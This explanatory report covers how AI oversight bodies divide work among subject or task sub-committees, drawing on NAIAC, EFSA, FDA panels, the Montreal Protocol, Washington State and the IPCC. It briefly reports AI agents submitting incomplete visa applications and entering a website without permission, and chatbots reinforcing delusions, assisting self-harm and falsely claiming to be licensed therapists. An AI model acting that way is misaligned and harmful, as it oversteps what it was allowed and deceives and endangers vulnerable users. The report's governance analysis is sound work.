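# Specialist sub-committees for AI risks: how governance bodies divide employment, mental health, warfare, surveillance and cybersecurity

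## What a specialist sub-committee is, and what has to be decided when one is set up

A specialist sub-committee is a small group that a larger committee sets up to examine one part of its work, with members who know that part well. Parliaments, drug regulators and professional bodies use such groups routinely. Bodies that oversee artificial intelligence (AI) need them more than most, because the risks they consider have little in common except the technology. In a single year one committee may have to judge whether chatbots are displacing junior office workers, whether long conversations with a chatbot make some users' delusions worse, how far an army may rely on software to pick targets, whether police may search a crowd by face, and whether a new model can break into a company's network. No member is expert in all five. A labour economist, for example, cannot tell whether the network attack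 in a test was a hard one.

The National Artificial Intelligence Advisory Committee (NAIAC), which advised the US president, had a similarly broad agenda. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *National Artificial Intelligence Advisory Committee Charter* (2024) limited it to 35 members, who had to cover job displacement, the use of AI in health care and cybersecurity, and who is responsible when an AI system breaks the law. At its first meeting, in May 2022, the committee split its 27 members into five working groups, with each member serving on two, according to the government technology news site MeriTalk.

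The parent body is the committee that creates the sub-committees and receives their work. Many parent bodies call their sub-committees working groups or task groups, but the name matters much less than the remit, which is the written statement of what a group may examine, for whom, and by when. A plenary is a meeting of all the parent body's members, where they either adopt a sub-committee's draft as the committee's position or drop it. The secretariat is the staff who organise meetings, papers and access to information.

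Secretariats have influence as well as administrative duties. In a US federal advisory committee, a government employee called the Designated Federal Officer approves or calls every meeting, attends it and may adjourn it. Secretariats are also small. By 2024 NAIAC had five working groups and a law enforcement sub-committee with four groups of its own (NAIAC, 2024). Its charter that year budgeted for the equivalent of two full-time staff and about $750,000 in running costs. Each new group relies on the same few people, so a parent body can easily create more groups than it can support.

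### Four choices for the founders

**Standing or temporary.** A standing group exists until someone abolishes it, and a temporary one ends with its task. Standing groups accumulate knowledge, which matters when developers release new models every few months and last year's findings go out of date. Temporary groups cost less, work to a deadline and recruit more easily, since a busy clinician may agree to four months but not four years. The White House's Super Intelligence Force, a task force on federal AI policy, is temporary. *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026) reported that its 120 days began when it adopted its charter on 15 October 2026. Four months leaves little time to gather evidence, and the task force commissioned its assessment of AI risks from the president's existing council of science advisers.

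A committee described as "standing" may not be permanent. Under the US rules on advisory committees, *Federal Advisory Committee Management* in the Code of Federal Regulations (2025), a committee ends automatically after two years unless the president or the agency head renews it or a statute sets a different term. Officials can also end one much sooner. WVIA's *The U.S. relied on these science advisers* (2026) describes a federal panel on long COVID that officials terminated before its first meeting. The same report cites an analysis in the journal *Nature* that counted more than 100 science-focused committees closed under the second Trump administration; the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, counts 150 at science agencies in 2025 alone. The White House called the dissolved committees "redundant, unnecessary, or ineffective". An agency head cannot choose to end a committee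 that Congress has made compulsory, so a founder who wants a group to outlast a change of government needs a law that requires it.

Whoever sets up a sub-committee has to decide whether it will advise or make binding decisions. An advisory group makes recommendations that others may ignore. A group that can grant or refuse a licence, order a change or impose a fine needs legal powers, a fair procedure and some route of appeal. Most specialist sub-committees only advise, and their advice goes to their parent body. In practice that advice can effectively settle the matter, because a parent body without the expertise to question a draft on malware, for example, will tend to approve it.

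**Who appoints the members.** The power to appoint may lie with the parent body's chair, its members, a minister or a legislature. For NAIAC, the Secretary of Commerce appointed the members, picked the chair and could remove anyone. Outsiders object most often to appointments. In August 2026 Democratic lawmakers pressed the chair of the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, to add workforce voices to its AI task force. They counted three people on it with "direct financial ties to the AI industry" (Bracken, 2026, *Democrats stump for labor representation on Fed's AI task force*). Federal law requires advisory committees to be "fairly balanced", but it exempts those the Federal Reserve creates, so the lawmakers could only request the change.

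Their complaint points to a real difficulty, because many of the people who understand the most capable models work for the firms that build them or own shares in those firms. This gives them a conflict of interest, meaning a financial, professional or personal stake that could bias their judgement. To address this, NAIAC's charter required members who served as individual experts to file confidential financial disclosures every year, and excluded members with a conflict on a matter from the quorum for it. It also allowed outside experts to assist a sub-committee without voting or taking part in its deliberations. This last rule suits AI well, because it lets a panel question a developer's engineer without giving the engineer a say in the finding.

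**Who the group reports to.** A sub-committee can report to its parent committee, an agency, a minister, a legislature or directly to the public. In the United States, this choice determines whether the public may watch its meetings.

### The United States rule on reporting

The Federal Advisory Committee Act of 1972 governs the outside groups that advise the executive branch. A committee under the Act must file a charter, announce each meeting at least seven days ahead, keep detailed minutes, and admit the public unless an official closes the session for a reason the law allows. The Code of Federal Regulations defines a sub-committee as a group that reports to an advisory committee and not directly to any federal official or agency. Such a group is generally exempt from the Act's requirements, whether or not its members also sit on the parent committee.

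Suppose a cybersecurity sub-committee drafts a recommendation that an agency should test every new model for its ability to attack networks. If the parent committee debates the draft and votes on it, the sub-committee may work in private. The sub-committee must hold its meetings under the same rules as the parent committee if it sends the draft directly to the agency, or if the parent committee adopts the draft "without further deliberations". The second condition is meant to stop parent committees from rubber-stamping drafts prepared in private.

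NAIAC's charter followed the rule closely. Its sub-committees could not give advice or work products directly to the president, the Secretary of Commerce or the agency that supported them, and the full committee had to deliberate and agree on any recommendation first. FedScoop's *Presidential AI advisers sign off on 10 priority recommendations for Trump* describes a virtual public meeting at the start of Donald Trump's second term, where the committee voted on ten priorities for him.

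The exemption has a contested history. Before 2001, sub-committees that did not function independently of their parent had to meet every requirement except the charter. The General Services Administration (GSA), which oversees federal advisory committees, reversed this rule. GSA's *Federal Advisory Committee Management* (2001) records its argument that the old wording applied the Act more broadly than Congress had, as well as the concern of many who commented. The commenters had some grounds for concern, because the U.S. Code (2023) defines an advisory committee to include "any subcommittee or other subgroup" that exists to obtain advice for the president or an agency. GSA's position holds only if a group that hands its drafts to a parent is not itself advising the government. That reading is defensible when the parent really does reopen the question, but much weaker when the parent meets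 twice a year, the minimum in NAIAC's charter, and has a dozen drafts to clear in an afternoon.

The public can normally see the draft that reaches the plenary and hear the debate on it, but has no right to hear the specialists argue over what goes into it. Developers may well speak more freely in a private sub-committee, though whatever it sends to the plenary can enter the public record.

When an agency sets up a committee by its own choice and wants a sub-committee to include people who are not on the parent committee, the agency head must first consult GSA and justify the need in writing, as for an entirely new committee. A parent committee with no psychiatrist would have to go through this process to add one to a sub-committee, while a committee that already has three could form a sub-committee from them without it.

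### What each subject needs as evidence

The experts differ between subjects, and so do the records they work from and the people who hold them.

A panel on employment needs labour statistics from surveys of households and employers, payroll and tax records, and job advertisements. Statistical offices, tax authorities and payroll companies hold these. The statistics arrive late and seldom show whether an employer uses AI, so the panel also needs usage data, which shows what tasks people give to a model and how often. Developers and the firms that resell their models hold this data.

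A mental health panel needs clinical evidence such as trials, case reports and hospital admissions, which clinicians, health services and universities hold. Records of what a chatbot wrote to a patient are on the developer's servers, though the patient may also have kept a copy. The panel would usually need the patient's consent or a specific legal power to link their medical file to these private chats.

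Warfare is the hardest to examine from outside because test reports, targeting records and rules for the use of weapons are mostly classified. Defence ministries, intelligence agencies and their contractors hold these documents, and members need security clearance to read them. Mixing secret and open work also risks exposing classified material. International Business Times' *House Intelligence Committee Is Dropped From Jensen Huang Hearing* (2026) describes a dispute over this risk as committees of the US House of Representatives prepared to question the head of the chipmaker Nvidia about exports in late 2026. The chairman of the Intelligence Committee defended keeping his committee out of the joint hearing, partly by arguing that classified material could spill into it. His committee was to hold a separate classified session, which Democrats said he had not yet formally requested.

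The useful documents on surveillance are often routine contracts and deployment records. Contracts show which police force or border agency bought a system, from whom and on what terms. Deployment records show where the system runs, whose data it searches and how often it picks out the wrong person. Public bodies and their vendors hold both kinds of document, and freedom-of-information law covers some of those held by public bodies.

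A cybersecurity panel works from vulnerability reports and capability evaluations. Vulnerability reports describe flaws in software, sometimes before the maker has a fix. Security researchers, software companies and national cyber agencies hold these reports. Capability evaluations test what a model can do, for example whether it can carry out a network attack. Developers and government testing institutes run most of them, and each result applies only to the version of the model they tested.

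### Confidential model information

Developers therefore hold part of the evidence on at least three of the five subjects, and often on surveillance and warfare too, when their models run inside a vendor's or a military's system. Confidential model information is what a developer knows about a model and does not publish. Some kinds would do far more damage than others if leaked, and they are listed below roughly from least to most sensitive.

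| Kind of information | Example | What a leak could do |
|---|---|---|
| Usage data, in totals | Share of requests that concern accounting | Help a competitor |
| Test results | Unpublished scores on a capability evaluation | Embarrass the developer; hint at what the model could do for an attacker |
| Incident logs | Record of an agent entering a website without permission | Expose victims and weaknesses that nobody has repaired |
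| Safeguards | How the filters that block dangerous requests work, and where they fail | Show attackers how to get past them |
| Weights | The numbers that make up the trained model | Give away the model itself, which the developer cannot recall |

Where some items sit on the scale depends on their content. A mathematics score is harmless, while a step-by-step account of how a model broke into a test network belongs near the safeguards. An incident log may also concern other people's systems as much as the developer's. MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the 'Cop on the Beat'* (2026), citing *The New York Times*, reports that agents being tested by the AI company Anthropic submitted 20 incomplete visa applications through the US State Department's website between May and August 2026. Conversation records do not fit the scale, because a leak would hurt the user most.

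No panel needs every kind of access. An employment panel can do much of its work with aggregate usage data, but a cybersecurity panel can do little without test results and some knowledge of the safeguards. Very few panels need to hold the model weights, because they can ask a testing institute to run the model and report back.

### Four ways to divide the work

Deciding how to split the work is partly a contest over territory. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that after the US midterm elections of November 2026, some incoming House committee leaders lobbied against a proposed select panel on AI to protect their own jurisdictions. The disagreement also reflects four distinct views on how the work should be split.

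- **A panel per subject:** each of the five risks gets its own standing group, so that labour economists weigh labour evidence and security engineers weigh attacks.
- **Division by type of work:** one group tests models, another collects incident reports, another drafts standards, and each does so across every subject.
- **One body with temporary groups:** a single expert committee keeps the whole field in view and forms a short-lived group when a question demands one.
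- **Existing regulators with a coordinator:** labour ministries, health regulators and cyber agencies each handle AI within their own field, and a small central office keeps them in step.

Actual bodies combine these approaches. According to FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members*, the AI consortium run by the US standards agency NIST has six task groups. Most cover a kind of work, such as testing or documentation, but one covers a subject, chemical and biological security.

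## The case for a standing panel for each subject

Supporters of standing panels would give employment, mental health, warfare, surveillance and cybersecurity a permanent group each, with its own members and remit, mainly to gain deeper expertise. A general committee with one psychiatrist has nobody who can check that psychiatrist's reading of a case report. A panel with eight psychiatrists can argue over whether a chatbot made a patient's delusions worse or only echoed them, so the parent body gets a finding that has held up under some expert disagreement.

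They also value continuity. Someone who has followed several generations of a model knows which of the developer's earlier assurances held up, and a temporary group loses that knowledge when it disbands. A standing panel also builds up a record of settled questions. In 1976 Congress required an expert panel to review every application for premarket approval, the route to market for the riskiest medical devices. Since 1990 the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the US regulator of medicines and devices, has decided for itself whether to call the panel, depending on whether the panel has already discussed the issues, as Endovascular Today explains. A regulator can skip a review on those grounds only if the panel has existed long enough to have discussed the issues before.

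A permanent panel also gives the public an obvious place to write. A warehouse worker who thinks software cut her hours can work out that she should write to a labour panel, and a family whose son stopped his medication on a chatbot's advice can work out that they should write to a mental health panel. Neither would think of writing to a working group on model documentation.

Subjects that get less attention may gain the most from a standing panel. After a large network attack, a general committee will spend its meetings on network attacks and postpone discussing the slow loss of clerical jobs, but a labour panel will still meet to discuss it.

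How far these advantages hold up depends on details of design, and the longest-running examples come from food, medical devices and the ozone layer.

### How a question becomes an opinion at the European Food Safety Authority

The European Food Safety Authority (EFSA), a European Union agency, assesses risks in food and animal feed, and the European Commission and national governments decide what to allow. Each EFSA panel covers a different area of the food and feed chain, and EFSA renews the panels' membership every five years. For 2024 to 2029, it appointed 180 experts to 11 panels, or about 16 to a panel, according to Food Safety Magazine's *EFSA Appoints 180 New Experts to Scientific Panels for 5-Year Term* (2024).

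Most questions come from the Commission, although the European Parliament and member states can also ask, and EFSA can set itself a task. EFSA's *Working practices* describes the steps that follow:

1. EFSA discusses the request with the Commission, including whether the deadline is feasible, and the two agree a mandate. This is EFSA's word for a remit, and it fixes the question, the terms of reference and the date.
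2. EFSA assigns the mandate to one panel, or to its Scientific Committee, and publishes it.
3. The panel usually forms a working group from its own members and adds scientists from specialist fields. The group reads the evidence, asks for more where it needs it, and writes a draft. EFSA often consults the public on the draft.
4. The panel debates the draft at its own plenary. A majority can adopt it, or the panel can send it back to the working group for another attempt.
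5. EFSA publishes the result, usually as a "scientific opinion", with any minority view on record.

No general committee has to approve an EFSA panel's opinion. In the US, by contrast, an advisory committee's sub-committee keeps its exemption from the open-meeting rules only if the parent body reopens its draft. EFSA relies on other safeguards. Its founding law, the European Union's *Regulation (EC) No 178/2002 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2002), lets Commission officials attend meetings and clarify facts but forbids them to try to influence the discussion. Rules that EFSA revised in 2017 limit members to three terms on the same panel. They also require each expert who takes part in adopting an opinion to declare for or against it, so nobody can stay silent and disown it later.

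Separate panels can end up using different methods. EFSA gave that problem to its Scientific Committee, which includes the chairs of all the panels and writes guidance on matters that affect several of them. One example in EFSA's *Scientific Committee* is which default assumptions to use when real data are missing. AI panels would also have many shared questions for such a committee. The cybersecurity and mental health panels, for example, would both need to know how long a test result stays valid after the developer updates the model, and it would be wasteful and confusing for each to make its own rule. Common methods do not guarantee agreement with outside bodies. In 2015, for example, EFSA and the World Health Organization's cancer agency disagreed over the weedkiller glyphosate.

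A governance body can redraw the boundaries between standing panels as subjects change. In 2024, for example, EFSA replaced its panel on food contact materials, enzymes and processing aids with two panels, one for enzymes and one for contact materials. The boundaries between AI panels would probably need revising more often than every five years.

EFSA's panels also benefit from a legal power that is separate from their structure. When a company applies to sell a product, EFSA can ask it for more data and pause the review deadline until the data arrive. The company wants its permit, so it has a strong incentive to reply. An advisory panel on AI has no such power and would not gain it by copying the panel structure.

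### The FDA's panels and the question of AI therapists

The FDA divides its device experts by medical specialty. Its *Charter Medical Devices Advisory Committee* (2008) describes a single committee of 18 panels. Seventeen cover specialties such as anaesthesiology, dentistry and radiology, and the last handles disputes between the agency and manufacturers. Most panels have up to seven voting members and two non-voting members who represent consumers and industry. Members serve overlapping four-year terms. The panels review applications, advise on how strictly to classify a device, and may recommend a ban, but the FDA makes the final decision. They meet in public unless the agency has legal grounds to close a session.

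This costs much more than most AI bodies spend. The FDA budgeted about $2.9 million for the panels in 2008, including nearly 15 full-time staff. NAIAC, the committee that advised the US president on AI, had the equivalent of two full-time staff.

Psychiatry is not one of the 17 specialties. The FDA recruits psychiatrists for its panel on neurological devices, alongside neurosurgeons and stroke specialists. When companies began to develop "AI therapists", the agency took the question to its Digital Health Advisory Committee, established in 2023 to advise on new digital technologies. Covington's *FDA to Convene Advisory Committee Meeting on GenAI Mental Health Devices* (2025) notes that the committee had last met in November 2024. The discussion of AI and mental health therefore took place in a standing committee organised around a technology, whose remit also includes wearables, virtual reality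 and cybersecurity.

The committee met online on 6 November 2025. FDA's *Digital Health Advisory Committee (DHAC) Meeting Brief Summary* (2025) reports that the agency had by then authorised more than 1,200 AI-enabled devices, none of which used generative AI for a mental health condition. The FDA therefore asked about a hypothetical product, which FDA's *24 Hour Summary of the Digital Health Advisory Committee* (2025) describes as software built on a large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT. A clinician would prescribe it to an adult with major depression who has refused therapy, and the patient would use it alone at home.

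Members agreed that such a device could reach people who face long waits or live far from a therapist, but they worried that it might miss signs of self-harm, give unsafe advice, or change its behaviour after the trials ended. They wanted trials to compare the device with something better than a waiting list, because comparison with patients who get no help makes almost any treatment look better than it is. They also wanted developers to measure how often the software misses a patient in danger, and whether users function better in daily life as well as whether their symptom scores fall. To make such devices easier to compare, they proposed a common scale of autonomy, modelled on the levels engineers use for self-driving cars.

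The FDA then asked what would change if the company sold the device without a prescription, let it diagnose depression by itself, or extended it to several conditions linked to sadness. The committee considered each version riskier than the prescription product, and the last the riskiest. Members thought that current systems cannot reliably rule out other illnesses or detect suicidal intent. For patients aged 21 and under, they asked for large trials supervised by specialists and said that input from child psychiatrists was essential.

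A general AI committee would struggle to produce advice of this kind. The experts who spoke to the committee disagreed about the evidence. Nicholas Jacobson of Dartmouth College reported that his team's chatbot, Therabot, had reduced symptoms of depression, anxiety and eating disorders in a randomised trial. Experts wrote its training material by hand, because earlier versions trained on online support forums and therapy transcripts gave unsafe or ineffective answers. Brooke Trainum of the American Psychiatric Association told the same meeting that there was no high-quality evidence that generative AI can deliver mental health treatment. A panel has to know enough about trial design to weigh Jacobson's result against Trainum's assessment.

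The meeting also showed the drawback of a narrow remit. The chair said at the start that the committee would consider only products intended as medical devices, not the general chatbots that many people already use for emotional support. Several public speakers discussed the general chatbots anyway. Two academics presented evidence that such systems can reinforce delusions and assist with self-harm, and that many falsely claim to be licensed therapists. The FDA asked the committee no questions about these products.

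Members found even the questions within their remit hard. Craven (2025), in *FDA questions on genAI-enabled chatbots raise concerns from expert panel*, described them as seemingly shocked and "at times, lost for words". A standing committee builds the experience its supporters promise only if it meets, and one meeting a year gives members little practice.

### The Montreal Protocol's industry committees

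The Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty under which governments phase out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, divides its technical experts by industry. Separate technical options committees cover foams, fire suppression, refrigeration and air conditioning, medical uses and chemicals, and the fumigant methyl bromide. Their co-chairs sit on a Technology and Economic Assessment Panel, which reports to the governments.

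Each committee assesses whether an industry can do without a particular chemical, and how soon. If a country wants to go on using methyl bromide on a crop after the phase-out date, it submits a request. The committee checks whether growers have a workable alternative and recommends an amount, and the governments decide. Fire engineers could not judge the alternatives for strawberry growers, which is a fair argument for narrow panels.

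The closest AI equivalent would be a surveillance panel that asks whether a police force could solve the same crimes without scanning crowds with facial recognition. Employment fits less well, because nobody has agreed to phase anything out, and a labour panel would spend most of its time finding out what is happening. Standing groups can also shrink when their work does. Under the treaty, medical uses and chemicals once had separate committees and now share one.

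### Subject groups in AI bodies

Washington State has run a thorough trial of subject sub-committees for AI. In 2024 its legislature created a 19-member Artificial Intelligence Task Force under the state's attorney general. The attorney general's office first announced at least eight sub-committees. An early task force list had twelve, including both "Climate and Energy" and "Environment & Energy". By the time of its *Interim Report* (2025), the task force had eight. It had merged transportation into labour, climate and energy into industry, and cybersecurity into the group on government efficiency.

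The mergers are unsurprising because 19 people cannot staff twelve groups. Even with eight, several members sat on three or more. The public meeting list of the Washington State Attorney General's Office shows one meeting for transportation and one for climate, both in August 2024, and none for a separate cybersecurity group. The Washington Examiner's *Attorney General's AI Task Force holds its first meeting* reported a plan for every sub-committee to meet at least monthly for two years. Eight groups would have held at least 192 meetings on that schedule, but the final tally was "more than 75".

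Few members were specialists in the way EFSA's are. A computer scientist chaired the health sub-committee, with an adviser to the governor, the state's chief privacy officer and a community advocate. A union official and a retail lobbyist led the labour group. Both groups learned much of their subject from witnesses, such as the state's medical and hospital associations. They were closer to small legislative committees than to scientific panels, so their record is better evidence on the value of dividing by subject than on the value of deep expertise.

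The interim report describes what the groups worked on, and *Washington State AI Task Force Final Report*, a lobbyist's note by Brewer (2026), tracks what happened to each proposal.

| Sub-committee | Proposal | Result by August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Health | Clinicians must make any decision to refuse care | Law: insurers may not rely on AI alone |
| Public safety | Police must disclose their use of AI | Law, but only for licence plate readers |
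| Industry, climate and energy | Grants for small AI businesses | Passed one chamber, died in the other |
| Labour and transportation | An advisory group to write principles for AI at work | Failed as an amendment |
| Education | More spending on science and technology teaching | No bill |
| Ethics and consumer protection, jointly | Adopt federal AI principles; disclose training data; govern high-risk uses | No bill for the principles; the other two stalled |
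| Government efficiency and cybersecurity | Guidelines for buying AI, in preparation in 2025 | Not among the final recommendations |

The task force also made three proposals, on companion chatbots, AI-generated child abuse images and a permanent advisory body, bringing its total to eleven recommendations. Lawmakers enacted four in whole or in part, according to the Washington State Attorney General's Office (2026).

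GeekWire's *As Washington state's AI task force winds down* (2026) covers a discussion at which Yuki Ishizuka of the attorney general's office said that the laws that passed were specific to a sector, where the harm to consumers was clearer. This modestly supports the case for subject panels, since a health group is more likely to write a health bill. But the labour and education groups also made specific proposals, and these failed. The technology industry opposed the broad proposals, and would probably have done so whoever drafted them.

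The record on neglected subjects is worse. Cybersecurity nominally had its own group until a merger, and none of the eleven recommendations is mainly about it. The labour group survived, but labour proposals failed in the plenary. Citizen Portal's *AI task force backs standing advisory body* (2026), a summary that software wrote from a recording of the meeting, reports that a proposal for six months' notice to unions before major AI changes failed in April 2026 by nine votes to eight. A proposal for stronger bargaining rights for public employees failed by twelve votes to three. The machine-written tallies need checking against the recording, but it is clear that a subject panel gets its subject onto the agenda and that the parent body can still vote down the proposals.

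Shortly before it disbanded, the task force recommended a permanent advisory body on AI, but no bill to create one exists yet. A new policy team in the attorney general's office carries on the task force's work.

NAIAC, the federal committee, divided its work along different lines. FedScoop listed its five original working groups as trustworthy AI, research and development, the workforce, US competitiveness and international cooperation. Only the workforce group was devoted to one of the five risks in this report. Surveillance was covered because the 2020 law that created NAIAC also required a sub-committee on law enforcement, whose subjects included bias and the use of facial recognition. A founder who fears that a subject will be neglected can likewise write a panel for it into the law.

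Even so, a law cannot make anyone ask for the advice. NAIAC was still advising Donald Trump early in his second term, but in October 2026 the White House's task force asked the president's science advisers about AI risks instead.

Canada has gone furthest in setting up separate councils. AM800 CKLW's *Prime Minister Mark Carney to take 'active role'* (2026) reports at least four. One at the innovation department gives the minister technical advice, one launched in March 2026 covers culture, and one on labour held its first meeting on 5 October. Unions make up most of the labour council, including those for nurses, teachers and building workers. This gives workers a clear place to take their concerns, but it also makes the council more a negotiating partner than a panel of experts. If it found that AI had destroyed jobs, employers would give that finding less weight than the same one from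 labour economists.

Days before the labour council met, Prime Minister Carney's office announced a fourth council with an "all of government" approach. Its members include the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, a former national security adviser and several business figures. Carney is to help set its agenda, particularly in areas where departments' mandates overlap. His government evidently thought the three specialised councils left gaps. None of the four is devoted to mental health, surveillance or cybersecurity.

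AI companies have set up subject groups too. In October 2025, OpenAI announced an Expert Council on Well-Being and AI, whose eight members work on subjects such as psychology and child development. Anthropic has a council of economists that advises it on its research into AI and jobs. These groups may see the company's plans before the public does, which an outside panel rarely can. But the company chooses the members and the questions and decides what to do with the answers, so these councils can help improve its products but don't oversee the company.

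### The shortage of independent experts

The most serious objection to subject panels is that narrow ones have too few independent experts to choose from. A parent body that wants fifteen experts on AI in general can choose among economists, doctors, lawyers and engineers, and turn away anyone with shares in a developer. If it wants eight people who can tell whether the network attack in a test was a hard one, many of those who qualify work for AI developers or sell them security services. Broad bodies such as the UN's scientific panel on AI also have to show their independence, but they can recruit from a larger group.

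The FDA's vacancy figures give this some support. *Medical Devices and Radiation-Emitting Products Committee Vacancies* lists 58 empty seats across the 18 device panels. Under the limits in the 2008 charter, that would be between a third and a half of all seats, depending on whether the list includes nonvoting seats. The panels for immunology, eye devices, obstetrics and clinical chemistry each lack five members. The Digital Health Advisory Committee, which accepts people from a much wider range of backgrounds, has no vacancies.

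Slow appointments could also explain the vacancies, so conflicts of interest may not be the cause. A panel's narrowness does not predict its vacancies well either, since the panel for heart and circulatory devices lacks only one member. At EFSA, the number of candidates rose by 40 per cent between 2017 and 2024, when the agency was also splitting one of its panels into two narrower ones. That count includes applicants with conflicts of interest, so it is evidence of interest in the work but little evidence of independence.

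The three older systems deal with the shortage in different ways.

| | EFSA panels | FDA device panels | Montreal Protocol committees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Division | Part of the food chain | Medical specialty | Industrial sector |
| Typical size | About 16 | Up to 7 voting, 2 non-voting | Varies |
| People from industry | May answer questions | One seat, without a vote | Full members |
| When expertise is missing | Outside scientists join the working group | Temporary voting members | Governments nominate more experts |
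| Who makes the decision | The Commission and governments | The FDA | The treaty's governments |

EFSA is the strictest about conflicts of interest. Its experts declare their interests every year and again at meetings, and the agency keeps industry employees off its panels. It can still call those employees as "hearing experts", who can explain a product without helping to write the opinion on it. EFSA's *External experts* mentions this role alongside membership of a working group. The agency can keep industry employees off its panels because it recruits across a whole continent.

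When an FDA panel lacks the right expertise, the agency may bring in members of its other advisory committees, normally no more than ten, or appoint consultants to vote on that question. According to FDA's *Medical Devices*, the agency pays panel members as "special government employees" for the days they work, which brings them under federal conflict-of-interest law. The law allows waivers, so the agency can still seat someone with a conflict if it needs that person enough. This approach suits AI well. A cybersecurity panel could keep four or five independent members and add a malware specialist for a single case.

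The Montreal Protocol openly allows conflicts of interest. People who work in the refrigeration industry sit on the refrigeration committee because they know which substitutes work. They disclose their interests, and governments that do not depend on any one firm make the decision. This method suits questions of feasibility, where competing firms can correct each other, but it would work poorly for an AI panel if most of its members came from the two or three firms under examination.

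The objection is therefore stronger for some of the five subjects than for others. Universities and statistical offices employ plenty of labour economists, so a labour panel could follow EFSA's strict rules fairly easily. Mental health is an intermediate case, because there are many psychiatrists but few have studied chatbots closely, and some of those already advise developers. Each new company council makes this a little worse, since an expert who has helped a firm improve its product is a doubtful judge of it. For cybersecurity, strict rules might leave a panel without anyone who has tested a recent model. A parent body would do better there with a small independent core that votes, specialists borrowed for particular cases, and developers' engineers who answer questions and then leave.

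## The case for dividing by type of work instead of by subject

Dividing by type of work eases the shortage of experts, because a body needs each kind of expert in only one group. Five subject panels would each want someone who can test a model, someone who can interpret a developer's usage data and someone who knows how safeguards fail. When the work is divided by type, one group measures what models can do, a second assesses their effects on people and institutions, a third works out how to prevent harm, and a fourth responds after something goes wrong. A developer then answers one request for test results instead of five.

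Supporters also expect clearer boundaries between groups. Suppose an employer installs software that tracks how fast its staff type and scores their mood from their faces. The employment, surveillance and mental health panels could all claim the case, or each could leave it to the others. Groups divided by type of work would not have to settle which subject the case belongs to. The testers would measure how often the mood scores are wrong, the effects group would study what happened to the staff, the prevention group would consider limits on such software, and the response group would deal with the employer.

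The steps also overlap, more in some subjects than in others. In cybersecurity, one team can test whether a model can break into a practice network, and another can count real attacks later. But nobody can measure whether a chatbot worsens delusions without studying people who use it, so for mental health the measurement and the assessment of effects are largely the same study. Employment has a similar problem, since scores on a test of office tasks are a poor guide to whether employers will hire fewer clerks. Dividing by step therefore works best for risks that testers can reproduce in a laboratory.

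### The climate panel's three working groups

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) is the best-known body that divides its work this way. Two UN agencies, for weather and for the environment, founded it in 1988, and 195 governments now belong to it. It does no research of its own. Its authors assess what other scientists have published, in three working groups:

- **Physical science (Working Group I):** how the climate is changing, and why.
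- **Impacts (Working Group II):** what the changes do to people and nature, and how both can adapt.
- **Mitigation (Working Group III):** how to cut emissions of greenhouse gases.

A separate task force maintains the methods that countries use to count their emissions. Farming, cities and health each have a chapter in the impacts group's report rather than a working group of their own.

Governments agree an outline before anyone starts writing. They and observer organisations nominate authors, and the working group's elected leaders choose among the nominees. The volunteer authors send a first draft to other experts and a second to experts and governments, and must answer every comment. For the 2021 physical science report, 234 authors answered more than 78,000 comments.

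Governments then sign off the documents, in more or less detail depending on the document.

| Document | What governments do |
|---|---|
| Full report of a working group | Accept it as comprehensive, objective and balanced, without debating the wording |
| Its summary for policymakers | Approve it line by line |
| Longer text of the synthesis report | Adopt it section by section |
| Summary of the synthesis report | Approve it line by line |

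Under line-by-line approval, any government can object to any sentence. The authors attend and check that each new wording still matches their chapters. This is slow, but a government that has agreed to every line finds it hard to dismiss the findings afterwards.

A core team that includes authors from all three groups writes the synthesis last, combining the finished reports into a shorter one without adding new research. In the latest cycle the working group reports came out in August 2021, February 2022 and April 2022, and the synthesis followed in March 2023. The physical science authors had stopped accepting new papers at the end of January 2021, so parts of the synthesis rested on evidence more than two years old. That delay is tolerable in climate science, but a synthesis on AI would describe models that developers had already replaced several times.

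A new body could fix the speed problem. A harder problem is that AI has no shared unit like the degree of warming, which lets the climate groups use one another's work. The physical science group estimates how much warming follows from a given path of emissions, the impacts group describes the damage at that level of warming, and the mitigation group compares ways of staying below it. An economist can't use a model's score on a hacking test to estimate how many clerks will lose their jobs, so a group that measures models would have to produce separate measurements for each subject. It could still use the same methods across subjects, such as ways of finding the limits of what a model can do.

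The climate groups overlap even with a common unit. The impacts group's 2007 report contained a notorious error about how soon Himalayan glaciers would melt, though the glacier specialists were in the physical science group.

### AI bodies that work in steps

The International AI Safety Report, chaired by Yoshua Bengio, grew out of the AI safety summit that Britain hosted at Bletchley Park in November 2023. It covers general-purpose AI, meaning models that can do many different tasks. The January 2025 and February 2026 editions both describe what these models can do, then the risks, then ways to manage them. Cyberattacks and effects on the labour market each have a section in the part on risks, so the report is divided by stage of assessment and covers subjects within those stages, as the IPCC does with farming and health.

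The order applies only to the chapters, because the report has a single writing group. The UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024) sets out the rules for the first report, which give the chair far more control than anyone has at the IPCC. The chair appointed the writers and had the final say on scope and wording. An advisory panel, with a nominee from each nation at the summit and one from the UN, was to meet at least twice and comment on drafts. Members who still disagreed at the end could have their view noted in a footnote or an appendix, but they could not block any of the text.

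These rules let the writers work quickly. They published an interim version in May 2024, within months of the rules being set, and the full report in January 2025. But the rules also mean that no government has committed itself to the findings. Because the rules barred policy recommendations, the writers could describe options for managing risks but not choose between them.

In autumn 2024, the European Commission's AI Office started work on a code of practice for general-purpose AI, which developers can sign to show that they comply with the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI. The drafting involved nearly 1,000 participants and four working groups. One group handled transparency and copyright. The other three divided the work on the most serious risks by step. One covered identifying and assessing the risks, another covered technical ways to reduce them, and the third covered reducing them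 through the way a company governs itself. Independent chairs wrote the drafts, and the participants commented on them.

The final code, published in July 2025, combines the three safety groups' work in one chapter. The chapter's ten commitments run from a written safety framework, through risk analysis and safeguards, to the reporting of serious incidents. The merger makes sense because a limit the assessment group sets on what a model may be able to do is of little use until somebody has decided what a developer must do when a model crosses it. Dividing the work saved effort during drafting, but the steps depended on one another too closely to stay separate.

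The code also shows how a process that could apply to any subject ends up applying to a few. For every model the code covers, developers must follow its steps for four named risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over the model; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Cybersecurity is the only one of this report's five subjects on that list. Developers must also consider other risks, including those to public health and fundamental rights, but have more say over which ones matter. The commitment on incidents is broader and includes serious harm to a person's mental health.

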